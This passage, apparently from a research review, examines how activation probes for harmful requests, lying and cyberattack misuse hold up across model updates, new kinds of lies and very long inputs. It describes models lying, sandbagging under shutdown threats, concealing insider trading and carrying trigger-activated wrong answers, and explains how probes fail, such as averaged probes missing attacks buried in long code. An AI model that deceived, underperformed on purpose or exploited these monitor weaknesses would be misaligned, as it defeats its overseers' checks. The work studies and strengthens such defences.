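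The direction between the class means can rotate without reducing how well a probe separates the classes. Suppose the probe's score is the first of two coordinates. The class means differ by (3, 0) in the base model and by (3, 1.73) in the successor, a rotation of 30 degrees. The scores still differ by 3 on average, so if their spread is unchanged, the probe separates the classes as well as before. A new probe could do better by also using the second coordinate. If the spread is 1 in both coordinates, the new probe could reach a separation of 3.46, so the old one keeps 87% of what is available, as the formula predicts. If the second coordinate has a spread of 3, it adds little information, and the old probe keeps 98%.

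The same angle could also come from a change that makes the probe less effective. If the difference between the means had kept its length of 3 while turning, only 2.6 of it would lie along the probe. The angle alone doesn't show whether the component along the probe has shrunk.

### Changing the prompts cost more than changing the model

On their original base models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840 on OR-Bench, between 0.09 and 0.24 lower than on XSTest. Moving a probe to a successor model never lowered its AUROC by more than 0.015 on either set.

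The probes may partly be responding to suspicious wording. Tsatsos trained a classifier on short sequences of characters, without any access to the models. It reached 0.728 on XSTest, far below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931, but 0.640 on OR-Bench, close to the Llama probe's 0.669. Wording may therefore explain some of the successful transfer. A prompt's wording stays the same when the model is updated, so a probe that relies on wording could keep ranking prompts much as before without having found a lasting representation of harm.

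The threshold transferred worse than the ranking, as in Shire and Kim's tests of public releases. At the default threshold of zero, the base probes flagged 59–81% of toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, that last share rose to 38–68%. That threshold isn't set for any particular false-positive rate, so these figures show the direction of the problem better than the rate a deployer would get.

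A threshold chosen on XSTest failed in the other direction. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but on the unchanged base models it caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because the probe gives these lower scores than XSTest's unsafe prompts. A deployer who tested the probe only on XSTest would greatly overestimate its detection rate.

### Simulated drift that reduced a classifier to guessing

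Sahoo and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from their simulated updates. Their toxicity classifier was a logistic regression on the final-token activations of two small Qwen models. At a drift of 0.028, its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

Confidence stays high because a logistic regression assigns high confidence to any score far from zero, whether positive or negative. Noise can flip a score's sign without leaving it closer to zero. A deployer who monitored only mean confidence could easily miss the collapse.

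If a drift of 0.02 means a turn of about 30 degrees rather than one degree, then distillation turned the safety direction about as far, yet the probes barely lost accuracy. The two angles aren't strictly comparable, because one is for single prompts and the other is for a difference between class means. Still, the contrast shows why the direction of a movement matters more than its size. Independent noise moves each prompt differently, which raises some scores, lowers others and scrambles the ranking. If an update instead adds the same vector e to every activation, every score changes by w·e and the ranking stays the same, however long e is.

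This reasoning also casts doubt on the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues. One of its three kinds of drift adds the same vector to every activation and then rescales each result to length 1. The rescaling should have little effect, so the AUROC should barely change, yet they report that it falls to near chance for all three kinds. They attribute the collapse at a drift magnitude of 0.02 to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79. At that ratio, normally distributed noise would flip the sign of a typical-sized score only about 5% of the time, far too rarely to bring the AUROC near chance. They acknowledge that real model updates may cause different drift.

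Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe text harder to separate. But their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion, so model size may also have affected the result. Tsatsos compared models of equal size and found the opposite for harmful requests.

### How much a cosine proves

A small angle between the original and fine-tuned directions doesn't show that a safety mechanism still works. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the direction associated with refusal in Mistral under different training methods. With one method, the direction kept a cosine of 0.976 with the original, but attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time, while another method gave a cosine of 0.718 and an attack success rate of only 1.0%. These results are a general reason not to rely on cosines, but they measure the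 model's own refusals rather than any detector's accuracy.

An ordinary cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, even though activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. It therefore compares two probes a and b with a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

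cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items explained 98% of the variation in AUROC when truthfulness probes were moved between subject areas, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The model stayed the same, so it is uncertain whether the correlation would predict AUROC as well after a model update.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that computing the weighted cosine also takes labelled examples from the new conditions, and a deployer who has those can measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly. Neither kind of cosine detects a uniform shift in scores. Varshney showed with constructed scores that a new threshold could mostly repair that failure.

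### The position of the tokens

The choice of tokens used for a probe may also explain some of the disagreement over AUROC. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Each prompt gave the text and then asked who had written it. Some probes used activations averaged over the text, and others used activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Laubrock then tested each probe on the other version of the same model.

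The average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at the text tokens, at any depth. At the last token, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe with a d′ of 2.5, a loss of 0.15 lowers the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.95, while a loss of 1.3 lowers it to 0.80.

Many of the text-token probes were already close to perfect, which could hide a loss. Short chat messages give the best test because they were the hardest of the three kinds of text. On these messages, the largest loss at the text tokens was 0.16, so the contrast with the last token remains.

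Laubrock's experiment is close to the comparison missing from the studies of harm probes, because it applies both kinds of probe to the same updates and texts. Its result is consistent with the larger losses of Duan's last-token probes. But its probes detect authorship rather than harm, and the last token of a question about a text may behave differently from the last token of a user's request. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations with that model's own mean and spread, so the experiment tests whether the direction still separates the classes, but not whether an old threshold would still work.

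CKA again predicted probe transfer poorly. In Gemma 3, it fell as low as 0.42 for the text activations, but the probes there still transferred well.

Changing the kind of text hurt the probes' performance far more than post-training did. Laubrock applied authorship probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, using the same Gemma 3 models. The probes' median d′ was about −0.46 (an AUROC of about 0.37), so they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages.

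### Checkpoints from pre-training

Training checkpoints show how a probe's performance changes over a much longer period. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B to predict whether a model would solve a given problem, then tested them on later checkpoints.

Liu and colleagues' "submodel" probe is a small neural network that takes activations from all layers as input. When fitted to the checkpoint at 200,000 training steps, it had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A second kind of probe, a LoRA adapter on the model itself, fell from 0.674 to 0.568. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adapter learns adjustments to particular weights, and that these adjustments become obsolete as the weights change.

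More training steps did not always mean a larger loss. The submodel probe's AUROC fell to 0.735 at 400,000 steps but was back at 0.763 at 800,000. The correct labels also changed during training, since a later checkpoint may solve problems that an earlier one failed, so a stable AUROC here means that the probe predicted the new labels about as well as the old ones. Both probes are nonlinear, and a linear probe was not much better than guessing at this task, so the result provides little evidence about how a linear harm probe would perform as its model changes.

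Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the model's weights. At the higher noise level, the model's average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the submodel probe's average prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, which was about 16 percentage points too high. As with harm probes whose threshold drifts, the probe's ranking changed little even though its scores became wrong, with AUROC falling only from 0.789 to 0.760.

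Sparse autoencoders show in more detail what changes after pre-training. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Feature drift* (Tsatsos, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied dictionaries learned on base models to the chat versions of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The reconstructions were 7% to 8% worse, and the old features remained relevant but became active in different patterns. A probe that relies on such a feature could therefore keep a useful direction but produce a different distribution of scores.

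Dictionaries trained on a base model don't always transfer to its chat version. Tsatsos cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that Mistral-7B's base dictionary did almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself, but that the base dictionary for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reconstructed its chat version poorly.

### Reinforcement learning and altered beliefs

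Reinforcement learning can leave a model's activations almost unchanged. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested public checkpoints trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main experiment because they had changed too little to test whether a probe withstands change.

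Other reinforcement learning degrades probes more. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a version of OLMo-3 7B as it learned to write code by reinforcement learning. Their probe identifies which of several tasks a prompt has assigned to a named item. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, dropping at every checkpoint they sampled. A probe retrained at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98%, but that figure measures lost AUROC, not accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha's result comes from one training run, and another retrained probe on the same run showed no clear decline, so it is uncertain how much information the model lost.

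Some updates change the property that a probe is meant to detect. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on invented documents to give them hidden behaviours, then applied truth probes fitted on the original models. For Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUROC at separating real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When they trained the same kind of adapter on the base model and added it to the chat model, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.83 with both methods.

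Part of the drop on Qwen may come from changes in the model rather than failures of the probes. The original model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, while the fine-tuned models gave it 53% on average. A probe that accurately tracked these estimates would have a lower AUROC on the fine-tuned models, because the labels are based on the facts.

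## Lie detectors on kinds of lies they were not trained on

Nobody can collect examples of every way a model might lie, so the builder of a lie detector usually tells a model to lie, trains on the results, and hopes the detector will also recognise lies the model tells for other reasons. The shift from instructed lies to other kinds often reduced lie detectors' accuracy far more than routine model updates reduced the accuracy of harm probes, and sometimes it reversed the detectors' ranking.

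### A probe trained on instructed lies

Much of this work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Each training pair contains the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's activations. An answer's score is the average of its token scores, and the threshold is meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

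*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the tests as moving from instructed lies to spontaneous ones. They included role-play, a simulated trader who conceals insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and it caught 96% of the role-play lies.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the ordinary answers. It should have averaged the scores within each answer first and used the 99th percentile of those averages. Detection fell to 73.2% with the corrected threshold, so that threshold must be higher than the original, which flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The error doesn't affect the AUROC.

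Even so, this kind of probe can work on some new lies. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it for more than 30 open models and tested it on trivia questions with 64 prompts that induce lying through means such as pressure and role-play. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. But they had tuned each probe on similar lies, which a deployer could not do for an unknown kind of lie.

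### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Geometry of Lies*, it holds 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. A lie is a statement that the model believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. The benchmark has seven settings:

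- Instructed deception: the system prompt tells the model to lie about whether a statement is true.
- Convincing game: the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- Insider trading: the model conceals its use of inside information.
- Harm-pressure choice: the model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it otherwise answers correctly.
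- Harm-pressure knowledge report: the model denies knowing the answer to such a question.
- Gender secret: a model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it.
- Soft trigger: a fine-tuned model answers true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt opens with a certain kind of phrase, such as a formal greeting (*Telling FIBS* (2026) lists the triggers).

Kretschmar and colleagues tested a probe trained on instruction pairs and a follow-up probe, which reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a pre-written "No". They also tested a language model that judges the transcript and, as an upper bound, a probe trained on the benchmark itself. At a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca answers, probes trained on instruction pairs had balanced accuracy near chance in most settings. The judge did best overall but could not detect lies in which the model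 denied knowing something it knew, because a transcript doesn't show what the model knows. Only the probe trained on the benchmark detected those lies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give AUROCs for four of the settings on Mistral. They added 1,000 examples of other deceptive answers to the benchmark's training pairs. Each cell gives the AUROC at a layer one fifth of the way through the network, the benchmark's depth, and then at a layer two thirds of the way through.

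| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other lies | Follow-up probe | Probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The last column shows that a linear probe can separate the two classes in every setting, so the activations contain a useful signal that the transferred probes miss. But that signal may reflect something other than lying. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the denied-knowledge setting are statements of ignorance, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues point out that checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

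They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." A probe trained on instruction pairs still had an AUROC of 0.779 at Llama's middle layer, so it detects something besides the wording. That may be a difference between the questions rather than lying, because the lies and the honest answers respond to different questions.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

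An AUROC of 0.12 means that a random lie outscores a random honest answer only 12% of the time, so the probe ranks the new cases backwards. Resetting the threshold, which corrected Shire and Kim's false-positive rates, does not help here, because a threshold low enough to catch the lies also flags most of the honest answers.

This holds whatever the shape of the score distributions. If a threshold flags a share f of honest answers and a share t of lies, every lower threshold flags at least t of the lies. The AUROC is therefore at least t(1 − f), which gives:

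t ≤ AUROC/(1 − f)

A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.12 catches at most about 12% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. To catch half the lies, it would have to flag at least 76% of honest answers.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC from 0.12 to 0.88, but a deployer needs labelled examples of the new lies to know that the sign is wrong. The reversal would also lower the AUROC on Mistral's convincing game, where the detector already works, from 0.76 to 0.24.

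A probe can rank honest statements as more deceptive than lies when it relies on something that accompanies lies in training but honesty in the new setting. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* created such a case by asking a model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects falsehoods from this person, so true statements count as the lies. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

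The choice of layer can matter as much as the kind of lie. On Llama's denied-knowledge lies, a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even at layer 40, it flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold set on Alpaca. A new threshold could only partly fix this. When Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of five Liars' Bench settings, so that the probe flagged 1% of that setting's honest answers, it caught an average of 32% of lies.

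### Lies in the model's own words

One explanation for these failures is that the model only reads the statements in instruction pairs, which somebody else wrote, so a detector trained on them may learn features that are absent when the model composes its own lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, with lies the models had produced themselves.

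To find a lie, they asked a question neutrally to establish what the model believed, then asked again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged the case with access to the full facts. The 12 settings covered several broad types of behaviour:

- Factual lies, such as a family's spokesperson denying a conviction that the model otherwise reports correctly.
- Sandbagging, such as choosing a bad chess move because the prompt threatens to shut down a model that plays too well.
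- Unfaithful explanations. A star marks one option in a multiple-choice question, the model picks it, and its explanation never mentions the star.
- Role-play, including disinformation and the continuation of conspiracy essays.
- Sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.
- Debates in which the model defends a lie over several turns.

Hopkins and colleagues first tried detectors that need no training. They asked each model whether it had lied, or showed it the transcript and asked whether "the AI" had lied, with or without a detailed definition of lying. The third-person question worked better. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so some of Qwen's score may reflect agreement between two large models.

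They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA to answer the question "Did you lie?", training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, little better than prompting, and more training didn't close the gap. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

Detectors transferred better between settings that looked similar. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII text worked well on chess sandbagging, where models also pretend to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never detected sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

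These results count against the view that mismatched training data explain most of the earlier failures. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide further evidence in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural-network probes on the instructed lies in Liars' Bench, which the tested models had written themselves. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on three other kinds of lies. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data made the probes better at detecting instructed lies but, on average, slightly worse at detecting the other kinds.

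A mismatch may still explain part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues did not train the same detector on comparable lies written by somebody else, so they can't say how much using the models' own words helped. Al Zami and colleagues raised a probe's average AUROC over five settings by 0.100, from 0.778 to about 0.88, by replacing instruction pairs with 3,285 of Llama's own answers. Those answers also came from different prompts, so authorship may not be the only reason for the gain.

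It is also unclear whether more varied training data would help. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve transfer. In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments on Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. The two studies used different detectors and lies, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

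### Transfer between datasets

A transfer matrix shows how well a detector trained on each dataset performs on the others. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports one for each of four sizes of Gemma 3, covering three kinds of deception: deliberately false answers to factual questions, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. The table gives AUROCs for two of the sizes.

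| Model | Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Instructed lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| | Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| | Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| 27B | Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| | Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| | Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Every probe is almost perfect on its own dataset. Across datasets, the average is 0.55 for the 4B model and 0.42 for the 27B model.

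Kumar used these and other results to test four hypotheses about how models encode deception:

- A single direction serves all kinds of deception. Kumar rejects this because no probe reached 0.90 on another dataset, and because the activations' main axis of variation gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed lies.
- Deception occupies a few dimensions. Kumar calls this weakly supported, since five dimensions were enough for an AUROC above 0.90 in every model, but no dimension passed a significance test.
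- Deceptive answers fill a one-sided cone of directions. The test was inconclusive.
- Probes really measure entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Kumar rejects this because removing the part of the signal related to entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

The case against a single direction is weaker than Kumar suggests. The main axis of variation isn't necessarily the best direction for detecting lies, and an ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data. Poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, so a shared direction existed even though training on one kind of lie hadn't found it.

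Kumar also concludes that a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures, but the reported transfer AUROCs are inconsistent. The layer analysis starts from averages of 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model, while the averages from the matrices are 0.575 and 0.418.

Layer choice mattered in another of Kumar's experiments. When the 27B model answered in styles such as pirate or Shakespearean speech, the AUROC of a probe trained on plain answers fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. Kumar reports that training on four styles raised the AUROC to 0.983 on four others. But the second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the four test styles. Most of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the change of layer.

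A small replication posted to an online forum in 2026 ran the same kind of test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across 30 cross-dataset tests. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually scored sandbagging responses as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

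This result gives little evidence about the original 70B probe, because the small models were run on answers that the 70B model had written, and the probes were trained differently. One preliminary check also had an AUROC of 0.9365, below the preset minimum of 0.94. The format of the answers may explain part of the reversal, because the role-play answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. In a follow-up on one of the models, a probe that averaged over the whole answer scored 0.221 on sandbagging, and one that used only the last four tokens scored 0.577.

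### Whether a distance could have forecast the failures

None of these studies predicted a failure from a distance measured beforehand. The closest candidate for such a measure is the covariance-weighted cosine between a probe trained on the old lies and one trained on the new lies. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* found that it explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in every condition, across three models and 24 datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

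The fit is so close because the two quantities measure nearly the same thing. Both depend on d′, the number of standard deviations by which the old probe separates the new classes. If the classes are balanced, their scores are normally distributed and an ideal probe could separate them very well, then:

cosine ≈ d′/√(4 + d′²)

An AUROC of 0.12 corresponds to a d′ of −1.66 and a cosine of about −0.64, so the cosine describes a reversal accurately. It cannot forecast one, however, because computing it requires labels. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* suggests that an unsupervised method might find the new direction without labels, but does not test this.

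A distance between two kinds of lies that is the same in both directions can't fully predict how well probes transfer between them, because transfer can be much better in one direction than the other. On Kumar's 4B model, a probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.874 on instructed lies, while a probe trained on instructed lies was close to chance on role-play.

The classifier-based divergence d_H needs no labels, but a classifier can easily distinguish a role-play dialogue from a multiple-choice question. If the classifier's error is 5%, d_H is 1.8, which allows flag rates to change by up to 90 percentage points.

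Similarity of format looks like a more promising predictor of transfer. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject had a perfect AUROC on lies about two other subjects when the template for lying stayed the same. Hopkins and colleagues also found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did. But they noticed this after seeing the results, and nobody has built a measure of surface similarity and tested it on new kinds of lies.

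### Uncertain labels

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and researchers have to infer that belief from the model's behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after GPT-5 reviewed them, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements. Some apparent lies may be unintentional. When a model chooses an answer because it is marked with a star, then explains the choice without mentioning the star, the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. A role-play prompt may also change what the model believes during the role-play.

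Cooney and colleagues checked Llama's answers in the harm-pressure choice setting with a second model that does not refuse harmful questions. The second model disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. If all those labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. But errors of this size can't explain an AUROC of 0.12, because random mistakes in fewer than half the labels move the AUROC towards 0.5 and never past it.

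Wrong labels can also hide what a detector responds to. In Kumar's dataset of instructed lies, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. The probes scored these cases as highly as successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both on the 4B and 27B models. The probes had probably learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies without being told to.

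Detectors still did poorly when there was better evidence that the model knew the truth. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, and kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They trained new detectors for each model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. The method also scored 0.50 when a prompt told an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, so fine-tuning wasn't the only cause of the drop. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the answers had been selected using that reasoning.

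*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks what a model believes before putting it under pressure to lie. For example, a customer-service model must first say whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and its later conversation is scored for deception only if it answered correctly. This rules out simple ignorance, but the model could still change its view during the conversation. Cooney and colleagues describe a deeper circularity: proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a benchmark can include only lies that some existing method can already expose.

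## Misuse detectors as production inputs change

Some changes in a detector's inputs are easy to foresee. For example, developers of a coding assistant can expect users to paste in whole repositories, making prompts far longer than those in a typical training set. Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem while building probes to flag cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

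The probes were trained on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 multi-turn conversations. To test the probes on long inputs, Kramár and colleagues combined short requests, some harmful and some benign, with large amounts of public code. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

The simplest design, a linear probe averaged over all the tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

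For example, suppose a token in a harmful request scores 4, any other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is at least 0. A prompt of 200 tokens, half of them harmful, averages 1.5. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9994, while a benign input averages −1. The probe would flag the longer input only if at least 20% of its tokens, or 180,000, were harmful.

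A lower threshold would not fix this. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 900,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.00105. The harmful request raises the average by only 0.00056, about half that. At a threshold that gives 1% false positives, the probe would catch about 4% of attacks. Detection would be harder on real inputs, because one repository's average can differ from another's by much more than 0.001.

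An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, so that some tokens count more than others. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a vector y. The probe then computes

score = Σ exp(q·y) (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

where both sums run over the tokens, and q and v are learned vectors. The product v·y is the token's score, and exp(q·y) is its weight. A full probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v.

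Unequal weights help on short prompts but can't compensate for a large increase in length. If each harmful token in the example weighs 100 times as much as a benign one, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but 1.1% in the 900,000-token input, where the score falls to −0.95. For the longer input to score 0, each harmful token would need about 2,250 times the weight of a benign one.

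The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and flagged none of the long benign prompts. It therefore flagged too little on long inputs, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes flag too much on them.

### Maxima over short windows

If the probe takes the maximum of the token scores instead, benign text elsewhere in the input can't lower the result. But a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If 1% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens contain a token above the threshold, and token scores are independent, then over 99.9% of benign prompts with 900,000 tokens will contain one.

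A compromise is to average over a short window and take the maximum over all windows. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. For a window ending at token t, the score is

v̄(t) = Σ exp(q·y) (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y), summed over tokens t − 9 to t

and the prompt's score is the largest v̄(t). In the example, a window inside the harmful request averages 4 however long the input is. Averaging also makes accidental high scores rarer. With the same standard deviation of 1, the highest single-token score in a benign input rises from about 1.7 at 200 tokens to about 3.8 at 900,000, while the highest ten-token average rises only from about −0.2 to 0.5.

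The table gives the results on long inputs. The thresholds came from validation prompts that included no long inputs.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, single-token maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, maximum over ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
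| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The moving average in the second row gives each new token half the weight, so it covers only a few tokens and behaves much like a single-token maximum. The window probe avoids both kinds of failure without long training examples. Training on long inputs did slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

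The 3% miss rate is uncertain. The published miss rates for the short-trained probes are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, although a table of dataset sizes lists 1,718. If the test set had 231, the window probe missed seven, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%. The rate also depends on how the deployer weighs misses against false positives. In the main results, a miss counted a tenth as much as a false positive on ordinary benign prompts. When Kramár and colleagues reduced this to a fiftieth, the thresholds became stricter and the window probe missed 9.96% of long attacks, still far fewer than the 92.21% missed by the plain attention probe.

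Windows may not help when the inputs don't drift. On public classification datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe performed about as well as the window probe, or slightly better.

### What reached production

Kramár and colleagues say their work as a whole informed Gemini's live probes, but they do not link the deployment to a specific architecture. The 3% miss rate, an experimental result, may therefore not apply to the live system.

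The paper recommends combining a probe, which needs little compute, with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

It is less certain that a probe can replace the language model. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, one of their window probes had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, although they write that this probe outperformed every language model they tested. With the stricter weighting, several probes beat Flash. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, which may matter more to a deployer than either difference in error.

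Other parts of the work remained experimental. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that missed 4.76% of long attacks. The search used some long inputs to score its candidates, so that figure is not a clean test of generalisation. The study covered only probes on users' prompts and left probes on the model's answers to future work.

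### High-stakes probes that transferred

A probe can still work when the input source changes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts written by GPT-4o. The six test sets came from other sources, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health and conversations with harmful requests. Five were written at least partly by people, and the sixth was synthetic.

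The best probes had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these sets, down from more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using such probes as a first filter, not as the only check.

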